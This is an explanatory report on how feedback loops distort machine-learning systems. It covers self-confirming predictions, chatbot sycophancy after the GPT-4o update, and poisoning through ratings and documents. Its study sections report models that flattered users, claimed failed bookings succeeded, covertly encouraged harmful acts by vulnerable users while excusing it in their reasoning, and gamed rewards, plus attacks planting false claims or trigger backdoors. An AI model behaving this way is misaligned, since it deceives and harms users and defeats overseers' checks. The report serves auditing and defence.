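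Monitoring can add to the danger by making a good model look inaccurate. The first model predicted that 40 patients would get worse and only 4 did, so it seems to exaggerate the risk tenfold. A good model looks worse as treatment improves and as staff follow its alerts more carefully. If staff had treated only half of the flagged patients, 22 would have got worse, and the retrained model would have kept the alert. Real wards would probably see smaller swings, because staff ignore some alerts and also notice sick patients without a model.

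One remedy is to record who received treatment and train the model to predict the risk without it, but this works only if the log includes untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Suppose doctors leave 10 of the 100 untreated because they look well, and 2 of those get worse. The model would estimate the untreated risk at 20%, half the true figure. Doctors' impressions are rarely in the data, so the model can't correct for them.

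Another idea is to count early treatment as a bad outcome, so that successfully treated patients still appear in the data as high-risk. The feedback then confirms the model's predictions instead of erasing the evidence for them, because every patient the model flags gets treated, and every treated patient counts as a correct prediction, whether or not the patient was ever in danger.

The choice of label can also create a self-confirming loop in healthcare. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs but predicted their healthcare costs instead. It favoured white patients over Black patients, so fewer Black patients got the support they needed. If a hospital retrained such a model on later costs, patients it had refused extra care might cost less as a result, which would seem to confirm that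 they needed less.

The safest evidence about untreated risk comes from sources that the model's alerts didn't affect. These include records from before deployment, similar hospitals that don't use the model, and trials in which doctors don't yet know whether the treatment works. Old records become less relevant as patients and treatments change, but a hospital shouldn't delete them just because they are old.

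### Do recommendations narrow people's tastes?

A recommender system may change what people like, or only what they click on. Pagan and colleagues simulated both possibilities, along with the other three loops, on a platform with 1,000 users and a single video. In most simulations, average interest in the video, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.7 for users in group 1 and 0.3 for users in group 2. The platform showed the video to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking was above 50%, and retrained its model after each round.

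When Pagan and colleagues simulated a feedback loop through the individual, each recommendation raised a user's interest and each round without one lowered it. Users whose interest started above 0.5 became more interested and the rest lost interest, until the two groups were far apart. But they built this effect on interest into the simulation, so it can't show whether recommendations change real people's tastes. It only shows that a small effect of this kind, repeated often enough, would split an audience.

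When the feedback loop acted through sampling, users who didn't get the recommendation left the platform, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to the larger group. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89. The platform lost variety although nobody's taste changed. The group 2 members who stayed were the ones who liked the video, so a survey of current users would have found them satisfied.

The loop through the outcome is the hardest to notice because it begins with an accurate model. A recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 0.2 and the lack of one lowered it by 0.2, while the user's interest stayed the same. After about 10,000 steps, the retrained model's predictions were around 0.2 above the true interest of group 1 and 0.2 below that of group 2. For an average user in group 1, whose true interest would still be 0.7, the model would predict a 90% chance of clicking and the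 user would click 90% of the time. The average squared error for such a user would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, because the recommendation makes clicks more predictable. The model would look better to the platform, while users would keep getting videos that interested them less than their click rates indicated.

Feedback made the system fairer when it looped through the features. The platform initially underestimated group 2's interest by 0.2, and the clicks it collected gradually removed the error. A loop through the training data instead put group 2 at a disadvantage. The model began with no useful information and learned only from users it had shown the video to. Retraining soon made it accurate for group 1, which got most of the recommendations, but its predictions for group 2 stayed poor for much longer. They eventually improved because noise in the data occasionally led the platform to show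 the video to someone in that group.

These simulations are a reason to measure narrowing on a real platform, but they don't show that it happens there. A log full of thrillers could mean that a viewer always preferred thrillers, has come to prefer them, or clicks on whatever is at the top of the screen. A platform could distinguish these by changing the recommendations for a random group of users and recording what they choose. In the outcome simulation, clicks from group 1 would fall back from 90% to 70% as soon as the recommendations stopped influencing them. If tastes had changed, the clicks would stay high for longer. The platform would also need to compare the variety of what people watch with and without its recommendations, since people might narrow their choices just as much when they search for themselves.

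### Signs an auditor can look for

If a model's accuracy rises on logged data while the results that matter do not improve, the feedback may be confirming its own evidence. In the patrol example, every forecast of the next recorded incident is correct, but the city is no safer. An auditor should plot the model's accuracy next to a result measured outside the log, such as victim surveys for a police department or cancelled subscriptions for a streaming service. When feedback erases its own evidence, apparent accuracy falls while results improve. In the first month on the ward, far fewer patients get worse and the model's apparent accuracy drops, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would recommend replacing the model.

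Shrinking variety in the training data is another sign. A simple measure of variety is the effective number of groups, which is 1 divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares of the data. Two equal groups give 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. The figure falls from 2.0 to 1.2 in both the sampling simulation and the patrol example, where the fall takes 100 days. An auditor can calculate it for neighbourhoods, types of customer or kinds of video each time the team retrains the model. A fall may have a harmless cause, such as a change of season, so the next step is to check whether the missing cases have also become rarer in the outside world. This measure would not detect the problem on the ward, because patients with the abnormal result keep arriving in the same numbers.

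The most direct check is to compare the new model with both its predecessor and outside data. If the new model agrees closely with the old one but not with an independent source, it may be learning from the old model's decisions. After 100 days of patrols, successive models would all place about 92% of crime in area A, while a survey of residents would find 50%. The pattern is reversed in the ward, where predicted risk drops from 40% to 4% in a single retraining even though 40% of untreated patients at other hospitals still get worse. A team should stop the release if predicted risk drops suddenly for exactly the patients whom staff had started to treat.

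The outside data have to be independent of the model, which can be hard to arrange. Police records from a neighbouring city may be shaped by the same forecasting software, and a survey of current users leaves out everyone who has left. A holdback group can provide a comparison within the system, but only if the team sets it up before the loop has changed the group's members. Fybish and Susnjak note that the effects of a loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while, so an auditor needs to repeat these checks over many retrainings.

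## Checking whether user feedback rewards the wrong behaviour

An auditor can catch many feedback loops by comparing a system's logs with outside evidence. This is harder for a chatbot trained on its users' ratings, because users may sincerely approve of an answer that harms them. The best-known case is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

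In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

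Before the release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, including tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among their measures, and the company had just trained the model to raise those ratings, so the ratings were not an independent check.

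Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model because it gave more weight to good metrics than to a few testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

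OpenAI's account is solid on what it changed, what its tests showed and when it acted, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In its May post, the company calls it an "early assessment" that the changes together made the model sycophantic. It believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI does not report in either post that it retrained the model with one change left out, which is how a team would measure each change's effect.

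The explanation is plausible, though, and it shows why testing changes one at a time can miss the problem. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.4 points of reward more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.15. The candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training starts to favour it.

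### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the standard result that ideal training, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, gives

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a user who states a false belief, they compare the average of e^(β × reward) over the answers that agree with the average over the answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when its average is higher.

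Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more than corrections. Training with β = 1 raises the share to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. A model that never agreed would stay at zero, because this training can only multiply the probability the model already gives to each answer.

The average reward alone can mislead a team. Suppose that corrections always earn 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0.6 and the tenth, which is particularly charming, earns 3. Agreeing answers earn only 0.84 on average. Under very light training (β = 0.1), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%, so a test after a short training run would be reassuring. But strong training concentrates on the highest rewards, so agreement rises to 25% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.

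Whether raters actually favour agreement depends on who they are and what they are rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three public datasets of human choices on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less validating one from how often it was the more validating one:

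| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right. The Meta researchers conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. But the largest figure in the table should concern anyone who trains models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chatbot Arena's voters, who rate answers to their own questions as ChatGPT's users do, leaned most towards validation when a user's moral argument was bad and needed correcting.

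The same study gives more reason than OpenAI had in 2025 to suspect that memory increases inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic and their messages were designed to invite agreement, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

User feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Before any training on human preferences, every base model leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and leaned further if that person was a professor. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from the base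 models but present in every checkpoint with later training. A team that removed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its reward would still need to test for both behaviours.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such training could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users played by another language model, which also rated its answers from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the cycle with the updated version.

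| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy chat wants to relapse into drinking, theft or violence | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

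These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy chat, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked whether she could take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

Most people in therapy would not reward such an answer, so the researchers also made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and behave well with those who liked blue. When the opening messages contained no clue, it had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation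 and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could mislead a team into thinking it had fixed the problem. Those tests also barely detected the harm, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training.

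Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter kept missing this even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

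This is an early result on models that are now old. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. Some of the settings were also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful habit enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.

Evidence from real users has since made part of the result more credible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any kind got a thumbs-up more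 often than average. Such risks were more common when users showed signs of vulnerability.

The results from Sharma and colleagues support the simulation's assumption that some people reward answers that may harm them, but don't show that a deployed model has learned to pick those people out. The researchers measured the potential for harm, which can arise without any targeting, and the users who leave ratings may not be typical.

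### What an average rate hides

Targeted harm to a small group of users barely shows up in an average. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model harms them in half of their conversations, the overall rate of harmful conversations is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations should expect to find two harmful ones, and has a 13% chance of finding none. The same 1% could also come from a model that gives every user a bad answer once in 100 conversations, which is a much less serious fault.

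Average approval can rise even when a new model gives some users harmful answers. Suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful answers and 50% of proper ones. If 1% of all conversations turn harmful, overall approval rises by 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points, which would favour the new model in an A/B test. Among vulnerable users, approval rises by 20 points.

Splitting the results by group reveals this only if the team knows which group to look at. The team could list obvious candidates, such as people who mention addiction or loneliness, but would be unlikely to think of people who like red. Starting from the model's behaviour is more promising. The team can run the old and new versions on the same logged conversations and first read the answers that differ most. Williams and colleagues likewise recommend inspecting suspicious outputs on conversations like those used in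 training, because a general benchmark may not contain the cue that triggers the behaviour.

### Changing users instead of serving them

Besides exploiting weaknesses that users already have, a system can score better by making its users more predictable, as in the earlier biased coin example. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training leads a system such as a news recommender to change its users in this way.

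An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. If changing readers would raise the system's score, the incentive exists. It stays hidden as long as training uses only the immediate result of each recommendation, because the benefit comes later. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

One test reduces the problem to two actions. In each round, an agent can "cooperate", which loses it half a point now and gains it one point in the next round, or "defect", which does neither. After a fixed deduction, always cooperating earns 0 a round and always defecting earns −0.5. The agent is meant to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should defect, and a basic learning algorithm did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the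 best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Copies that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to have higher scores when they were compared, so the training kept them.

In a simulated news service, showing an article raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and the audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Like Pagan and colleagues, the researchers had built the effects on readers into their simulation, but they also showed that a stronger selection method can make more use of those effects.

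A company can create the same incentive without population-based training. If it tries several chatbot versions for three months and keeps the one with the most loyal users, the long selection period gives an advantage to versions that make people dependent on them. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by constantly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to the next. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation. The equivalent in a deployed system would be to reassign users to different versions often, but the news result suggests that a team shouldn't rely on this.

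### Does every reward hack become a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about training on real users. They accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk there than in simulation, but argue that it is also more likely to be caught, so each "attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report". People trying to get work done will object, whereas in a simulated task the score is the only check on the model's behaviour.

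For the argument to work, users have to notice the failure, dislike it and react in a way that the company records:

| Failure | Do users notice? | Do they mind? | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | Yes, within minutes | Yes | Complaint or deleted edit |
| Code with a hidden security flaw | Perhaps months later | Yes, by then | Accepted edit |
| A false booking confirmation | On the day of travel | Yes, by then | Thumbs-up |
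| Flattering advice about a quarrel | Often never | No | Thumbs-up and another visit |

Cursor's product mostly falls in the first row, so the argument is reasonable for it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the second row is a real gap. The team discovered even the needless clarifying questions, one of the two reward hacks described earlier, by monitoring how often the agent made edits. The engineers also say their argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", which is what a team needs to check.

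*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the last row directly. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment recorded people's intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked who apologised later. But a company that read only the ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better.

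*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery and stopped using it for conversation, though they still used it for practical tasks. If these users leave no ratings, the company loses the feedback that would have corrected the model. Another user wrote that people begin to accept the flattery because they are lonely.

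The GPT-4o episode suggests that user feedback can both miss a problem and help reveal it. Users in the A/B test liked the update, but within two days of the full release, OpenAI's monitoring, which included user feedback, showed that something was wrong. The behaviour may have been so blatant that enough people objected once hundreds of millions had access. A milder version, or one aimed at 2% of users, might have stayed in place.

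### Longer-term measures, smaller weights and expert review

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help when people discover the harm later. For example, Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had drafted, and a thumbs-up given before sending can't reflect that regret. But satisfaction and loyalty are poor measures of harm that users never recognise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people wanted to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Training over a longer period also means that a model can earn more reward by changing its users. Williams and colleagues saw no clear increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, but their training was unstable at that length, so the result is only weak evidence that longer periods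 are safe.

Checking what happened later is safer than asking users how they feel later. A team can check whether the booking exists or the code still works after a month. It can also ask a random sample of users weeks later whether they regret acting on the advice. The team should keep some of these measures out of both the reward and the choice between versions, or they will stop being independent, as the thumbs ratings did.

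Limiting the weight of user signals is simple and worth doing, but a limit that is safe on average may not be safe for everyone. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary reward and a flattering one 0.7, while typical users rate them 0.5 and 0.8. The candid answer scores higher overall as long as user ratings have less than 40% of the weight. A vulnerable user might rate the same answers 0.1 and 1.0, in which case the flattering one scores higher at any weight above 18%. At a weight of 20%, a model that can tell these users apart gets the most reward by being candid with typical users and flattering vulnerable ones. If the primary reward scores both answers equally, user ratings determine which scores higher overall, even at a weight of 1%.

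Shapira and colleagues suggest a more precise correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the first example above, where agreement earned one extra point, the penalty would be one point, and the share of agreeing answers would stay at 20%. The method needs a reliable way to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is difficult outside factual questions. It also preserves any sycophancy the model already had, and Yao and colleagues found some in every base model they tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead recommend checking separately how raters treat valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the examples where raters reward the wrong answer.

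Replacing users' votes with an AI judge can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when trained with judges told to play those qualities down. They had picked the values most likely to have this effect, and among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, a team might well put "supportive" in its judge's instructions without expecting harm.

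Only the human experts in OpenAI's process noticed a warning sign, so their weakness was a lack of authority. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It also plans an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. But experts who chat with a model as themselves would probably miss behaviour that appears with other kinds of users. They also need to play the part of vulnerable users and read conversations that real users rated highly.

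An automatic grader can help experts choose which conversations to read. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one that matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless conversations, and 1% of 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would flag 92 of the 100 harmful ones and 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about one flagged conversation in ten would be harmful, so the grader is far too unreliable to use without expert review. But experts who read the flagged conversations would find harmful ones about ten times as fast as by reading at random.

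## Protecting the feedback store and the people in it

Users who reward flattery are giving their honest opinion, but others give false feedback on purpose. If a system learns from anyone's feedback, these users can add to its training data. The feedback store also holds what users typed, which some will later want the company to remove.

### What happened to Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it imitated a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). Within hours, Tay was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch, when it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

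Microsoft first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets.

The public evidence doesn't establish that users corrupted Tay by teaching it, although it is often described that way. Many of the worst tweets were text that users had told Tay to repeat, and it is not publicly known whether repeating was a built-in feature or something the bot had learned. Other offensive tweets were not repetitions, such as Tay's answer "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. That answer could have come from parameters that Microsoft's software updated during the day, from a store of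 users' phrases, or from the public data that Microsoft had used to build the bot.

The repair depended on the cause of the failure. If Tay only repeated users, Microsoft could have switched off the repeat feature and kept the model. If users' messages had changed the model's parameters, engineers would have had to restore an earlier checkpoint and clean the log before training again.

Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). But a list of banned words would not stop "It was made up", because the sentence contains no vulgar words.

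### Planting false claims through ratings

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers has less power than Tay's users seemed to have, because the model writes the text and the user can only approve or reject it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could still plant a false claim this way. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like any other user. The attacker upvoted false answers, and the researchers then trained the model on these ratings mixed with ordinary ones.

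Most of the tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were malicious. For a false claim about an invented animal, training raised the share of two-choice questions in which the model picked the false claim over the correct answer from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a team that relied on such a test would have missed the problem.

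The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the financial news, it went back to its original answers even after training on up to 2,000 malicious ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. But when the attack promoted insecure code, only 200 malicious ratings led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

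The training method also mattered. The main results come from KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the figures were 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below 65%. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. The study is good evidence that ratings can change more than a model's tone, but weaker evidence that one user could plant a fact in a large commercial chatbot.

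A large volume of honest feedback may protect a model less than it seems to. In the financial news test, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer on 73% of two-choice questions. This is probably because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings are about other things and don't counteract them.

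Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern for documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid malicious documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

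An attacker who can write whole documents has far more control than one who can only rate answers, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to thumbs-up clicks. But both studies suggest that a company should worry about the number of malicious examples as well as their share, because the same attack may still work after the company's feedback grows tenfold.

### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta studied the problem with real users. In 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States on a public website. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the site asked for a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot apologised. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches, which gave the researchers time to filter the data.

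Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 of the resulting conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 30% of users fell into this group. Paid workers then judged samples of messages, with three workers for each:

| Users' reaction to the bot's message | Share the workers judged good |
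|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90% |
| None | 83% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 46% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38% |

A thumbs-down was therefore a much stronger signal than a thumbs-up, but workers often disagreed with it. Hostile users' ratings were not much worse than other people's. Workers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in adversarial conversations and 92% in other conversations. Much of the feedback from these hostile users seems to have been sincere, so a team that discarded all of it would lose many useful labels.

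The researchers next trained models to predict whether a message was good. A model trained on about 94,000 user ratings was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings often conflicted with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 labels from paid workers gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%. Filtering helped much less than using paid workers' labels, although paid workers also labelled the test messages, which favours the models trained on their labels.

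The updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. In an earlier test, training a smaller version to imitate users' messages lowered its score from 83.3% to 79.0%.

To see which filters work against which trolls, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a controlled test. A small model learned to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples, with about ten from each simulated user. In most tests, half of the users were trolls. The filters trained models on part of the data and checked whether they agreed with the labels in the rest. They then removed suspicious examples, suspicious users or both. The table shows the final error rates:

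| Method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who mark subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the bad examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Checking users as well as single examples worked best against ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. No method worked against the last kind of troll, who submitted only abuse that was hard to recognise, and three of the filters made the damage worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Filters that rely on the model's judgement are least reliable on the kinds of messages the model has not yet learned to classify.

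### Five defences and whom they may silence

Rate limits are the simplest defence. If each account can contribute five ratings a week to training, an attacker who wants 100 malicious ratings needs 20 accounts for a week or one account for 20 weeks. The limit works better when the model is trained on a sliding window of recent data, because one account can never have more than about 20 ratings in a month-long window. But the limit can also discard useful feedback from small groups. If three speakers of a rare language each give 40 useful ratings a week, it cuts their weekly contribution from 120 to 15. A team could set a higher limit for languages or topics with few contributors, though an attacker may then target those languages or topics.

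Trust weighting gives more influence to users whose feedback has been reliable. One of Ju and colleagues' methods scores each example as

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where f is the probability that a model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. The method removes examples with low scores. Suppose α is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, and the model gives a certain label a probability of 0.3. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.6 and the label stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.25 and the same label goes.

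This score measures agreement with the model, not honesty. If the model misclassifies friendly expressions in some dialect as abuse, a speaker who correctly marks them as safe will repeatedly disagree with it, and their trust score will fall. The next model will then train without the labels that would have corrected the mistake. It is safer to calculate trust from questions whose answers have been independently checked, including some in that dialect.

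Outlier removal discards ratings that differ sharply from what the model or other users' ratings would predict. It catches careless clicks and crude attacks, but it also discards valid feedback, such as a rating from a patient with a rare condition who correctly rejects advice that suits everyone else. In Ju and colleagues' test with ordinary trolls, the best filter found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not troll examples. A team can reduce the loss of valid feedback by setting outliers aside for review instead of deleting them.

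Human reviewers can look for patterns that a filter misses, such as 20 new accounts that all approve the same unfamiliar claim. A random sample may contain too few of those accounts' ratings to show the pattern, but grouping the upvoted answers by topic would make it easier to see. Reviewers can also miss things. Workers rated as good 46% of the BlenderBot messages that users had marked as inappropriate, and some of those users may have understood an insult that three reviewers missed. Keeping the user's label alongside the reviewers' majority label lets the team check later whether the disagreements come from one group.

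Provenance records show which account each piece of feedback came from, along with the prompt and model version already in the log. The team can use them to find everything a malicious account contributed and, if datasets are versioned, every model trained on it, though the records don't prevent an attack. The prompt is worth keeping because it may look odd even when the rating doesn't. However, people may not report a problem if their name is attached, especially if they are complaining about an employer or describing abuse. A company can replace names with random account codes and restrict access to the key that links the two. If it deletes the key, it can no longer find a user's records when that user asks for them to be deleted.

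### Consent to train on conversations

Users of BlenderBot 3 had to accept terms that allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. A box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research" was ticked by default, but users could untick it for any conversation. Meta told users in the terms not to include personal information, and the researchers tried to remove identifying details before workers saw the text or the training program used it.

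This is more openness than many products offer, but a pre-ticked box shows only that the user didn't object. A user also can't consent for a friend whose illness they describe. And once a company has published a conversation, it can't recall other people's copies if the user changes their mind.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all trained on conversations with their consumer chatbots unless the user switched this off, and generally left out business customers' data by default. However, if a user who had opted out gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI could still train on the whole conversation. A person who clicks thumbs-down to complain about an answer may not realise that this also submits any medical history earlier in the conversation. Companies could avoid the problem by asking permission when the user clicks, and by storing the user's choice with the log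 entry so that the training program can check it.

Opting out also changes the data. If people who discuss their health or debts opt out more often, the next model is trained on fewer such conversations and may handle them worse. This is a reason to earn users' trust or pay volunteers for examples, but it hardly justifies making it difficult to opt out.

### Memorised text

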